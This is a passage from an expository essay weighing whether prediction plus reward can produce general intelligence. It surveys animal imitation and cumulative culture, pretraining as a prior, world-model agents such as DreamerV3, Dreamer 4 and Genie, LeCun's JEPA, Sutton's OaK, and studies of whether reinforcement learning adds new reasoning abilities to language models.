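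Both accounts count against a strong version of the assumption, that any generative model and any reward would be enough. Zador and Byrnes agree that evolution found something important, though they differ on whether it was mainly good wiring or mainly a good learning algorithm with suitable rewards. Zador compares evolution to reinforcement learning, with offspring as the reward. This comparison does not support the assumption, because an arbitrary model and reward would still lack what evolution found.

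### Do animals learn by imitation?

Sutton thinks that imitation contributes very little. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said that animals have basic learning processes for prediction and for trial and error, but none for imitation. Babies wave their hands and move their eyes without any example to copy. Schools do give examples, but squirrels learn without schooling, and Sutton believes that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

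Patel replied with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat so that it is not poisonous, and nobody could work them all out alone. Young hunters have to copy their elders, and may then improve a detail. Sutton accepted this, but called imitation "a small thing on top" of trial-and-error learning and prediction. A critic in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* observes that Patel was thinking of the intelligence used in science and engineering, while Sutton was thinking of that of infants.

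The evidence that infants imitate is less clear than many popular books suggest. According to Byrnes, researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns copy an adult who sticks out their tongue, because babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music.

Sutton's claim about other animals is too strong. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave chimpanzees a task that they did not solve on their own. After the researchers taught some of them the solution, others learned it from other chimpanzees. *Apes have culture but may not know that they do* adds that chimpanzees can imitate, although it is not clear that their traditions in the wild depend on it.

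In cumulative culture, each human generation adds to the skills it inherits, until people can do things that no individual could have invented. Dean and colleagues tested for this by giving a puzzle box to groups of preschool children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. As *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* explains, longer sequences of actions produced better rewards. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* reports that the more advanced solutions spread among the children but not among the chimpanzees or monkeys. The children also imitated, taught and shared, which the other animals did not. This does not prove that imitation made the difference, since children differ from chimpanzees in many other ways.

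One such difference may be a willingness to abandon old habits. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, chimpanzees that had learned a laborious way to get a token out of a box watched a high-ranking female use a quicker one. Few switched until the researchers made the old method much less efficient.

A group can accumulate more knowledge if it passes on what it knows more reliably. Suppose a group discovers one useful trick per generation and, each generation, has a 10% chance of forgetting each trick it already has. Its knowledge will level off at about ten tricks, when it forgets one per generation on average and discovers one. If the chance of forgetting is 50%, it will level off at about two.

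But transmission doesn't always require people to copy each other's actions. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, Zwirner and Thornton (2015) asked chains of people to build baskets that could carry as much rice as possible. Some could watch the previous builder or receive lessons, while others could only examine finished baskets. The baskets improved just as well in the chains that saw only finished baskets, although those builders copied less faithfully. Teaching did make the baskets more robust.

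This partly supports Sutton, because people can benefit from culture without a special process for imitation. Byrnes goes further in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), arguing that people imitate because they want to, and that this desire comes from reward. For example, people are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and less likely if someone they despise does. If Byrnes is right, prediction and reward produce imitation, given suitable social drives.

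Culture still contributes a good deal. The basket builders needed other people's baskets, however they learned from them. Human childhood also seems to leave a lot of time for learning from others. *Development of social learning and play in BaYaka hunter-gatherers of Congo* notes that the average hunter-gatherer male depends on others for food until he is 18, whereas chimpanzees feed themselves from age five or six. One theory is that people need the extra years to learn complicated skills. A person who had to rediscover everything would fall far short of the working definition of general intelligence, because most of the tasks in it are products of culture.

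### Can pretraining replace evolution and culture?

Pretraining gives a machine direct access to much of what people have written. Patel argues that imitating people provides a good prior, a reasonable starting point for further learning. A model that begins with sensible approaches will sometimes get the right answer, and reinforcement learning can then make it do so more often.

Byrnes illustrates the size of this head start with invented but plausible numbers. A model with random parameters might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a correct proof of a difficult theorem. Pretraining might raise the chance to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning might then raise it to 30%. On these numbers, pretraining doubles the chance about 156 times and reinforcement learning doubles it about 8 times. Without pretraining, the model would almost certainly never produce a correct proof to reward.

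Sutton rejects the idea that pretraining provides a prior. He argues that a prior is a first guess about the truth, and a language model has no truth to check its guesses against. It learns what a person would say, not what will happen, and without a goal, nothing it says can be right. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that AI methods that rely on computation and learning eventually outperform those built on human knowledge, and he expects this to happen again. Researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and move beyond it, but in his experience they get stuck. On a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel answered by comparing pretraining data to fossil fuels, which are not renewable but did not lead civilization to a dead end.

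Sutton's point about truth holds for models that have only been pretrained. Once developers add a reward, a model can be right or wrong about how to earn it, and its pretrained habits become its first guesses. The Navier–Stokes proof is good evidence that a system that starts from pretraining can go beyond what people already know. Sutton replied to an earlier example that mathematics is more like planning than like learning how the world works. His reply limits how far this success generalizes, but it does not show that pretraining was the wrong starting point.

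Another objection is that pretraining copies the products of evolution and culture without copying the abilities that produced them. Byrnes points out that pretraining turns the words a model reads directly into words it will write, and that nothing in a human brain turns observations into behaviour this way. Hearing someone speak improves a listener's predictions, but the listener still needs a reason to say the same thing. Even the action prediction errors found in mice train a mouse only on its own movements.

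Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no shared language created a new sign language with its own grammar, whereas a language model trained on text without any grammar would have no grammar to imitate. Training by reward may not have this limit. In 2017 Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel trained simulated agents to cooperate without any examples of human language, and the agents developed a simple language of their own.

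Zador's bottleneck suggests that pretraining is under much less pressure than evolution to produce quick learners. Evolution could pass on only compact rules through the genome, which may be why it produced animals that learn quickly. Pretraining can store the knowledge instead. A model with a trillion parameters stores more than a thousand times as much as the human genome, even at one byte per parameter, and developers pass all of it on to the next stage of training.

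Pretraining looks like a good substitute for the written part of culture but a doubtful one for evolution. A pretrained model might be able to prove theorems yet struggle with office work, because mathematicians publish their proofs but few firms write down everything a new employee learns from colleagues.

Dubey and colleagues' games could be used to test this. A pretrained model could play the original game and the version with every visual clue hidden, without practicing either beforehand. If it matched people on the first but did much worse than people on the second, pretraining would have given it human knowledge but not a human ability to learn. If it matched people on both, there would be much less reason to think that evolution supplied something pretraining cannot.

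## Agents that learn a model of their world and plan with it

Reinforcement learning agents can learn from less real experience if they also practise inside a learned model of their world, as Sutton's Dyna did. Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed this idea since 2019 in the Dreamer agents. These are probably the machines closest to what the hypothesis describes, because each has a generative model of its surroundings and a policy that learns from reward inside that model.

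The term "world model" is used loosely. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), even a policy can count as containing one implicitly, which is the sense in which Richens and colleagues proved that general agents must have one. Dreamer's world model is explicit, so the agent can run it forward to predict where a series of actions would lead.

### One training cycle

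DreamerV3, the third version, consists of three neural networks that learn at the same time. The world model predicts what will happen, the critic is a value function, and the actor is the policy. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe a cycle that works roughly like this in a video game:

1. An encoder compresses the image on the screen into a much shorter code. A decoder tries to rebuild the image from the code, so the code has to keep most of the information in it.
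2. From a memory of earlier steps and the agent's last action, the world model predicts the next code, the reward and whether the game will end.
3. The agent practises. Starting from a stored moment, the world model generates 16 imaginary steps, with the actor choosing the actions. The critic estimates the value of the situation at the end. Actions that turned out better than the critic expected become more probable.
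4. The actor plays the actual game. It picks each action directly, without first using the world model to compare alternatives.
5. The agent stores the new images, actions and rewards, and the networks train again on a mixture of old and new experience.

Without its weights and some refinements, the world model's loss for one step is

L = −log p(x | h, z) − log p(r | h, z) + KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)]

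where x is the image, r the reward, h the memory and z the code. The first two terms measure how badly the model reconstructs the image and the reward. The third measures the distance between the codes the model predicted, p, and the codes the encoder produced once it had the image, q. If the encoder is certain of the code and the model had given it a probability of 0.25, this term is 1.39, the same as a language model's loss on a token with that probability.

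The encoder could make the third term very small by giving every image the same code, but the codes would then be useless. Hafner and colleagues therefore ignore the term whenever it falls below 1, so that training focuses on reconstruction.

Sixteen steps is 0.8 seconds of Minecraft, so the agent depends on the critic to estimate any later rewards. Suppose an imagined sequence brings a reward of 1 after ten steps and ends in a situation that the critic values at 4. With Dreamer's discount of 0.997 per step, the sequence is worth 0.97 + 3.81 = 4.78. If the critic had valued the starting point at 4, the actions did 0.78 better than expected. Dreamer averages several estimates of this kind, on the same principle that spread value backwards through Sutton's maze.

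### From Doom to diamonds

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber made this design work on images in 2018. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes its three parts: a network that compressed the images, a second network that predicted future compressed images, and a controller that trained on those predictions instead of real frames. In a scene from the shooting game Doom, controllers trained only on predictions could play the actual game.

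DeepMind's MuZero (2020) learned a model that predicted only what mattered for choosing a move: the reward, the value of the position and which moves looked promising. The model did not try to reproduce the board or the screen. Before each move, MuZero used it to search through possible continuations. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without having the rules available in its search, and it learned 57 Atari games. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

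Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks. The table shows most of them.

| Tasks | Experience for each task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games | 200 million frames | Better than MuZero, with a fraction of the computation |
| 26 Atari games, with little practice | 400,000 frames (2 hours of play) | Better than every method compared except EfficientZero |
| 16 games with random levels | 50 million frames | Better than specialized methods |
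| 30 tasks in 3D worlds that test memory and navigation | 100 million frames | Better than agents with ten times as much experience |
| 20 simulated robot tasks, from images | 1 million steps | Better than specialized methods |
| Finding a diamond in Minecraft | 100 million steps (about 1,400 hours) | All ten training runs found diamonds |

Every agent used the same settings, which is unusual in reinforcement learning. This is difficult partly because rewards vary enormously in size between tasks. DreamerV3's networks predict numbers on a compressed scale, where 1 becomes 0.69 and 1,000 becomes 6.9, so a game with huge scores no longer needs its own settings.

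The Minecraft result attracted the most attention because DreamerV3 learned without any human examples. A player has to collect wood, make tools and find iron before mining a diamond, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes. The agent received a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones, starting with a log, and could make a tool with a single command. Hafner and colleagues also made blocks break faster. In the normal game, a player must hold the mouse button down for up to 400 steps to break a block of wood, and an agent choosing at random among 25 actions would do that about once in 10⁵⁶⁰ attempts. Even with this help, DreamerV3 finds diamonds only occasionally, which *TransDreamerV3* (2025) suggests may be due to a lack of long-term memory.

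Hafner and colleagues trained a new DreamerV3 agent for each of the 150 tasks, and they list a single world model for many domains as future work. In Chollet's terms, the learning system is fairly general, but each skill program it produces is narrow. An agent trained on Minecraft has learned nothing about Atari, and would have to start again from random parameters to play it.

One of their experiments bears directly on the hypothesis. On 14 tasks, they tested one version of the agent whose codes were not shaped by reconstructing images, and another whose codes were not shaped by predicting rewards and values. Removing the influence of reconstruction hurt performance far more. So most of what made the codes useful came from modelling the environment rather than from reward.

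### One agent for several tasks

Dreamer 4 is closer to a single agent with many skills. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft. It did not interact with the game until the test. Its network, with 2 billion parameters, first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players on 20 tasks and predict the reward for each one. Finally, the agent improved its policy by acting within its own predictions. A later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this process resembles how developers train language models.

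In 1,000 hour-long games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron one 29% of the time, and it found a diamond in about seven games (0.7%). Hafner and colleagues also trained Gemma 3, which Google had already pretrained on far more text and images, to imitate the same players, and it made an iron pickaxe 11% of the time. Dreamer 4's practice inside its world model also improved on imitation alone, especially for the harder milestones. This is good evidence that prediction and reward each contributed.

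However, all 20 tasks belong to one game. The researchers also gave the agent its tasks in a fixed order during the test, so it did not have to work out that diamonds require an iron pickaxe.

The world model needed few examples of what the controls do. The researchers trained it on all the video but included the players' key presses and mouse movements for only 100 hours of it. By two measures of image quality, its predictions of the effects of actions still showed at least 85% of the improvement gained from including all the recorded actions. In another test, they supplied actions only for the game's ordinary landscape. The model could still predict the effects of actions fairly well in two other regions, an underworld of lava and a land of black towers, where it had trained only on video without actions. If this works outside games, a robot's world model could learn mostly from ordinary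 videos, which rarely include machine-readable records of people's actions.

SIMA 2, a DeepMind agent, covers a much wider range of games. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) trained one of Google's Gemini language models to imitate people in ten virtual environments, then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose success could be checked automatically. A single agent plays all ten, from a Viking survival game to one about a goat, using only the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it completed 65% of its tasks, compared with 31% for its predecessor and 71% for people. These averages are for games it trained on, and people failed some tasks because of time limits as short as three seconds.

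SIMA Team also tested SIMA 2 in games it was not trained on, including Minecraft, and reports that it generalizes robustly. Its game training used only English, but it can follow instructions in French or emojis because it inherits those abilities from Gemini. It also improved in unfamiliar games by playing them, while Gemini set the tasks and scored its attempts. But The Decoder notes that it still struggles with tasks that need long-term planning or many steps.

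SIMA 2 is better evidence of generality than DreamerV3 but weaker evidence for world models, because it is a language model that acts as a policy and does not plan with a world model. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its system, Agima, uses one model to propose an action, generate a picture of the likely result and continue planning from the picture. It learns to do this from supervised examples, then uses rewards for finishing tasks to learn when to explore more alternatives. In four environments, the agents improved in settings outside their training. This transfer is promising for the hypothesis, but four environments are a small sample.

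### Why long forecasts fail

DeepMind has also built world models that are not limited to one game. Genie 3 generates a world from a written description and lets the user move through it in real time. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report that the model's worlds stay largely consistent for a few minutes and its visual memory goes back about a minute. DeepMind tested the model with a version of its SIMA agent, which pursued goals by sending movement commands while Genie 3 generated the consequences. But the agent could do little besides move around, and Genie 3 could not reliably simulate several characters interacting.

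Genie 4, released on October 27, 2026, adds sound and more realistic events. It supports only about a minute of continuous interaction, according to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, and objects can change or drift, especially in longer sessions. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of a user who turns a corner in a castle and comes back to find an extra tower. An agent learning to find its way around the castle would learn the wrong layout. DeepMind has shown Gemini writing a plan for a robot while Genie 4 simulates the steps, and lists the training of agents such as SIMA as a future use.

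Part of the problem is that each predicted frame becomes an input to the next prediction. If a model is 99% accurate per step and its mistakes are independent, the chance of a perfect forecast is 85% for Dreamer's 16 steps, 37% for 100 steps, and 0.004% for 1,000. A person takes about 24,000 actions to find a diamond in Minecraft. The model would need 99.997% accuracy per step to have a 50% chance of forecasting that many steps without a mistake.

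In practice, mistakes are not independent, because one wrong frame can leave the model working from input unlike anything in its training data, which makes the next frame more likely to be wrong. But many mistakes are harmless. If an agent plans to chop down a tree, a missing axe will spoil the plan, but a cloud of the wrong shape will not. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says that errors should be judged by their effect on planning rather than by how well the model fits the data.

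Engineers can slow the accumulation of errors. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap had Dreamer 4 predict each clean frame directly, instead of the change needed to remove noise from it. This and a matching change to the loss cut the measured difference between generated and real video from 124 to 57. They also added a little noise to the past frames given to the model, to make it tolerate small imperfections. People who tried 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, succeeded at 14. The best earlier Minecraft model allowed five, and often generated large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. But Dreamer 4's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

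An agent that trains inside a model can also learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Some of Ha and Schmidhuber's controllers learned to move in ways that stopped the model's monsters from shooting. These controllers scored very well in the model but poorly in the actual game, though making the model's forecasts more random reduced the problem. Training by reward makes this failure likely, because if a model is accurate about 99 plans but greatly overestimates the reward from the hundredth, the policy will learn the hundredth.

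Frequent contact with the real environment helps with both problems. DreamerV3 starts its imagined sequences from situations it encountered in the game and keeps collecting new experience, so if its model wrongly predicts a good outcome, playing the game reveals the error fairly soon. Dreamer 4 doesn't collect new experience during training, so its training objective instead penalizes the policy for moving too far from what the human players did.

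### LeCun's objection to predicting pixels and words

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that models like these predict the wrong thing. A video of a tree in the wind contains thousands of moving leaves, and nobody can or needs to predict where each one will be. His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). It predicts an abstract representation of what comes next, to avoid modelling unpredictable noise, as *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence* puts it. In a simple form, the model minimizes

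‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

where x is the present observation, y a later one and a the action in between. E is an encoder that turns an observation into a list of numbers, and P predicts the later list from the earlier one. E can leave out the leaves, since nothing requires it to reproduce the picture. It could also leave out everything, the same danger that DreamerV3 avoids by reconstructing images, so designers of JEPA models need some other way to keep the representation informative.

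A JEPA model is not generative, because it cannot produce new examples of its data. MuZero's model is not generative either. If LeCun is right, the hypothesis would need to refer to predictive models in general. That would be a fairly small change to the theory, but a large one for companies that have invested in language models and video generators.

The main result so far is in robotics. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 (2025) on more than a million hours of video, then on about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. A robot using it could move specific objects on command without having seen them before, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. The robot uses the model to predict the results of possible movements, then chooses those whose predicted result is closest to the representation of a picture of the goal. Moving an object is a short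 task compared with finding a diamond. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build models that predict the effects of actions more generally.

DreamerV3's results partly support LeCun, since its actor and critic learn entirely from compressed codes, without pixels. But the results also show that the codes themselves depend heavily on reconstructing pixels during training, at least in games, where small details often matter. Hafner and colleagues did not test JEPA's way of learning codes, so their experiment does not settle the dispute.

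The evidence that language models learn a model of the world is also mixed. Transformer describes a 2022 experiment in which a small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board and used it to choose moves. In a later experiment, models learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but the map implicit in their predictions contained impossible routes. Good prediction therefore does not guarantee a sound model of the world, and the map's errors would become apparent when a driver had to leave the usual route.

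### Sutton's objection to small steps

Sutton agrees that agents should plan with a world model, but he objects to making it a low-level simulator of physics. In a July 2026 talk reported by Hu (胡, 2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, he called this understanding of world models extremely narrow. In his view, an agent should be able to use its model to answer a question such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?", which people answer without imagining every footstep of the commute.

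His proposed design is OaK, short for Options and Knowledge. An option is a way of behaving that continues until some condition holds, such as walking until one reaches the station. The agent learns what each option leads to, and can then plan with whole options:

Q(s, o) = R(s, o) + γᵏ V(s′)

Here R is the reward collected while option o runs, k is the number of steps it takes and s′ is the situation at the end. If an option takes 400 steps, brings no reward and leads to a situation worth 10, the option is worth 3.0 with Dreamer's discount. The agent can work this out with one prediction instead of the 400 that a step-by-step model would need.

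Errors accumulate less when a planner takes larger steps. If it treats each of the 12 milestones on the way to a diamond as one option and predicts each outcome with 99% accuracy, the whole forecast is right 89% of the time. But the outcome of a long activity may be harder to predict than the next frame, and with 90% accuracy per option, the whole forecast is right only 28% of the time. The planner also needs good options, and learning these takes experience too.

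In both Minecraft experiments, people chose the intermediate goals. Hafner and colleagues rewarded DreamerV3 for each milestone and gave Dreamer 4 its tasks in order. Sutton wants the agent to set its own goals by choosing features of its situation that seem important and learning an option to bring each one about. That would partly answer Roitblat's complaint that people still formulate the problems for AI systems. Sutton acknowledged in his talk that OaK cannot be built yet, and said that AGI might take 5, 10 or even 20 more years. That week he and Khurram Javed, a researcher at the University of Alberta, announced a company, Oak Lab, to develop agents that learn continually from their own experience.

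## Does reinforcement learning give a language model new abilities?

DreamerV3 starts from random parameters, so it learns everything it can do in a game by playing that game, through prediction and reward. A language model's abilities are harder to trace because, before developers train it by reward, it has already learned from trillions of tokens, including many worked solutions to problems like those used in that training.

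Some researchers think the reward only makes the model more likely to give good answers that it could already give. Others think it can create abilities that the base model lacked, as the hypothesis assumes.

Suppose a base model solves a hard problem in 2% of its attempts, and reward training raises this to 53%. The base model would probably have solved the problem at least once in a hundred attempts, though most users would say that it learned to solve the problem through training.

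### The best policy when drifting has a cost

Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point, so that it doesn't lose its fluency or exploit flaws in the reward. The model then maximizes

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is a complete answer, r(y) its reward, π₀ the base model and π the trained one. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise, and β sets how heavily training penalizes it.

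To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*. So the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β).

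Suppose a correct answer has a probability of 2% and earns a reward of 1, while all other answers earn 0. If β is 0.25, the correct answer's weight becomes 0.02 × e⁴ = 1.09, and the total weight of the wrong answers stays at 0.98. The correct answer's new probability is 1.09 / (1.09 + 0.98), or about 53%. An answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, because its weight is zero whatever its reward.

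Language models never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, and with a small enough β the formula can make even a one-in-a-billion answer likely, so it does not prove that reward can only select. The practical obstacle is that the model must produce an answer before the reward can reinforce it. If the model makes eight attempts at a problem, an answer with a probability of 2% turns up at least once 15% of the time, but a one-in-a-billion answer will almost certainly never turn up.

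The formula also treats each problem separately. A real model uses the same parameters for every problem, so learning to solve one can change its chance of solving another for which it has never been rewarded.

### Counting attempts

To see whether a model can solve a problem at all, researchers use a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent,

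pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 2%, this is 18% for 10 attempts and 87% for 100. Researchers average the result over a set of problems.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@100. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises its success rate on one to 90% but lowers the other to zero. Its average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, but its average pass@100 falls from 87% to 50% because it can no longer solve the second problem.

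Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. They compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards, allowing up to 1,024 attempts on the hardest problems. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

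They also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, as they trained it on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
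| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps helped about as much on new problems as on the training problems. After that, pass@1 rose another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones, while pass@256 on the new problems fell by more than 4 points. The later training seems to have mostly fit the model to its training problems.

A model with hundreds of attempts could get some answers right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems in a set of grade-school questions. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 it answered, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Luck is even less likely to explain the results in programming, where a solution has to pass a series of tests.

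The trained models also solved few problems that the base models had not. In a competition with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the training they studied adds no fundamentally new reasoning. They attribute this to the huge number of possible answers. A model can explore them only by starting from the answers pretraining made likely, and most attempts that stray far from those are nonsense and earn no reward. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions (distillation) beat its base model however many attempts each was given.

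But selection alone cannot explain why the trained models could no longer solve some problems. In the ideal policy above, the probability of a right answer never falls. The losses must come from the way real training works, where the model makes few attempts per problem and updates for one problem disturb the answers to others. Yue and colleagues found that making 32 attempts per problem during training, instead of 8, helped slightly at large k, which suggests that some of the narrowing is a fault of current methods.

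Their tests also left little room for improvement. The base model in the table already solved 96.2% of another standard set of problems within 256 attempts, so a new ability would hardly have shown up in those results.

### When the model does gain something

In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia tried training for much longer, putting a model with 1.5 billion parameters through more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original failed no matter how many attempts it made. On some mathematics tests, though, the trained model did no better than the original at large k, or did worse, as Yue and colleagues had found. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a technical report on the same kind of training, records gains of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

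The training penalized the model for drifting from a reference model, but the researchers periodically replaced the reference with the current model. In the formula, this lets the gains compound. With a β of 0.25, each round of training multiplies the odds of the right answer by e⁴, or about 55. One round raises the probability of a right answer from 2% to 53%, and a second raises it to 98%. If the model ever produced a right answer that had a one-in-a-billion probability, six rounds would raise that probability to 96%.

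These results are good evidence that long training can do more than short training, but weaker evidence that training creates new abilities. The starting model was already distilled, so it had learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions. A model can also fail a puzzle because it formats its answer incorrectly, in which case training may have taught it little more than the right format.

A cleaner test uses skills that no model could have seen in pretraining. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Lifan Yuan and colleagues invented functions that change strings of letters. A function might reverse a string or repeat its last letter, for example. The researchers first taught a model what each function does, then hid the definitions and rewarded the model for working out combinations of two functions, such as f(g(x)). The model improved at longer combinations that it had never trained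 on. It did not improve in this way when they rewarded it only for single functions, or when they trained it to imitate correct solutions to the two-function combinations.

Suppose a model applies each function correctly 30% of the time when it has to combine several. It will solve 9% of two-function problems, which is often enough to earn some reward, but only 0.07% of six-function problems. If practice on two-function problems raises the rate for each function to 90%, the model will solve 53% of six-function problems without having practised any. Repeated selection has built a new ability, as with the ten-step solution in the reply to Roitblat, but here easier problems replace the rewards for partial progress.

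Whether an ability is new depends on how many attempts we allow. Someone who believes in selection could rightly point out that the original model would also have solved a six-function problem in ten thousand attempts. But with enough attempts, random strings of tokens would solve it too, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. A few hundred attempts is a sensible limit when a computer can check the answers easily. In an office where nobody can tell which of 256 reports is the right one, pass@1 matters much more, and users will notice the gain when a model goes from 2% to 53%.

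In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (December 2025), Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue tried to reconcile the conflicting results. They trained models from scratch on artificial reasoning problems, so they knew exactly what each model had already seen. Reward training raised pass@128 only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the problems were at the edge of what the model could do. On problems the model could already solve, reward training only made it more reliable. The model also needed to have seen a little of a subject in pretraining before reward training could build on it.

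This explains why studies of easy problems find selection. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 grade-school problems that a small model, always choosing the most probable token, got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 random attempts, and a single attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time, so these problems were already well within its reach. In another experiment, accuracy rose from 30% to 41% when training continued for 2,000 more steps after it seemed to have levelled off. The paper concludes that short training mainly brings out what the model can already do, while longer training can add modest improvements in reasoning.

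Problems beyond the edge of a model's ability are harder to train on, because the usual algorithm learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) got around this with a small amount of teaching. They let a model make 256 attempts at each problem, then picked 10 problems it had solved only after more than 32 attempts and 10 it had not solved at all. They trained the model to imitate a stronger model's solutions to these 20 problems, then gave it ordinary reward training. They went through this process three times with each of five models.

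Reward training with a few examples from a teacher raised pass@256 on three mathematics tests by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models. Without the examples, reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that a few examples can help a lot, but the new ideas came from the teacher, so the method would be hard to use on a problem that no teacher can solve.

### When should reward enter training?

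Developers usually leave reward until after pretraining, although the hypothesis describes continual refinement. There is some theory to support that order.

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied a simple task in which a model has to multiply a list of numbers, each either 1 or −1. In the training data, a quarter of the answers are long and write out the running product after every number, while the rest are short and give only the final result. Neural networks learn the step-by-step method easily, but learning to produce the result in one step seems to take an enormous number of examples when the list is long.

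After pretraining on lists of 50 numbers, the model imitated this mixture. It wrote a long, correct answer a quarter of the time and otherwise guessed, which made it right 62.5% of the time. But when it always chose the most probable token, it did no better than a coin toss, even after training on millions of examples.

The first token of a long answer is the first number in the list, and half of the short guesses begin the same way. Once the model has written that token, the long answer has a weight of 0.25 and the short one has half of 0.75, or 0.375, so the model is more likely to stop than to continue. Continuing becomes more likely only if long answers make up more than a third of the data, which is the threshold that Tsilivis and colleagues found.

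Training now uses only the correct answers. All the long answers are correct but only half of the short ones are, so the share of long answers rises from 25% to 40%. After the first token, the weight is now 0.4 for continuing and 0.3 for stopping, so the model continues to the end. In the experiments, accuracy rose from 50% to 100% after very little reward training, while the answers grew from one token to 50.

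Here reinforcement learning only selected the long method, which the model already knew. But prediction alone would have needed an impractical number of examples to achieve the same result. The theory assumes that the pretraining data contains good solutions, even if they are rare. That is plausible for school mathematics, but not for work that nobody has written down.

Training by reward can help a model early in pre-training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and then trained the copies by reward on grade-school mathematics. After this training, a copy that had seen 4 billion tokens solved about 18% of problems on the first attempt, up from about 2%. By 10 billion tokens, reward alone worked as well as the standard sequence of imitating worked solutions and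 then training by reward.

Pass@32 rose too. But when Bansal and colleagues first trained a model to imitate worked solutions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. They suspect that the model had already learned how to solve those problems through imitation, so reinforcement learning did little more than select among solutions it could already produce.

This cannot be the whole explanation for what Yue and colleagues found, because their mathematics models went straight from pretraining to reward training. Their pretraining may have included enough worked solutions to have the same effect. Also, 32 attempts is fairly few, and some of the reversals Yue and colleagues saw appeared only after hundreds. Early reward training was also unreliable. Some runs that started from copies trained on 4 to 10 billion tokens did not improve at all, and the results above exclude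 those runs.

On harder, competition-style problems, reward alone worked less well. Making the model four times larger did not increase the gain from reward, but adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning to its pretraining did. So even when reward comes early, how much it can improve a model depends heavily on the model's pretraining data.

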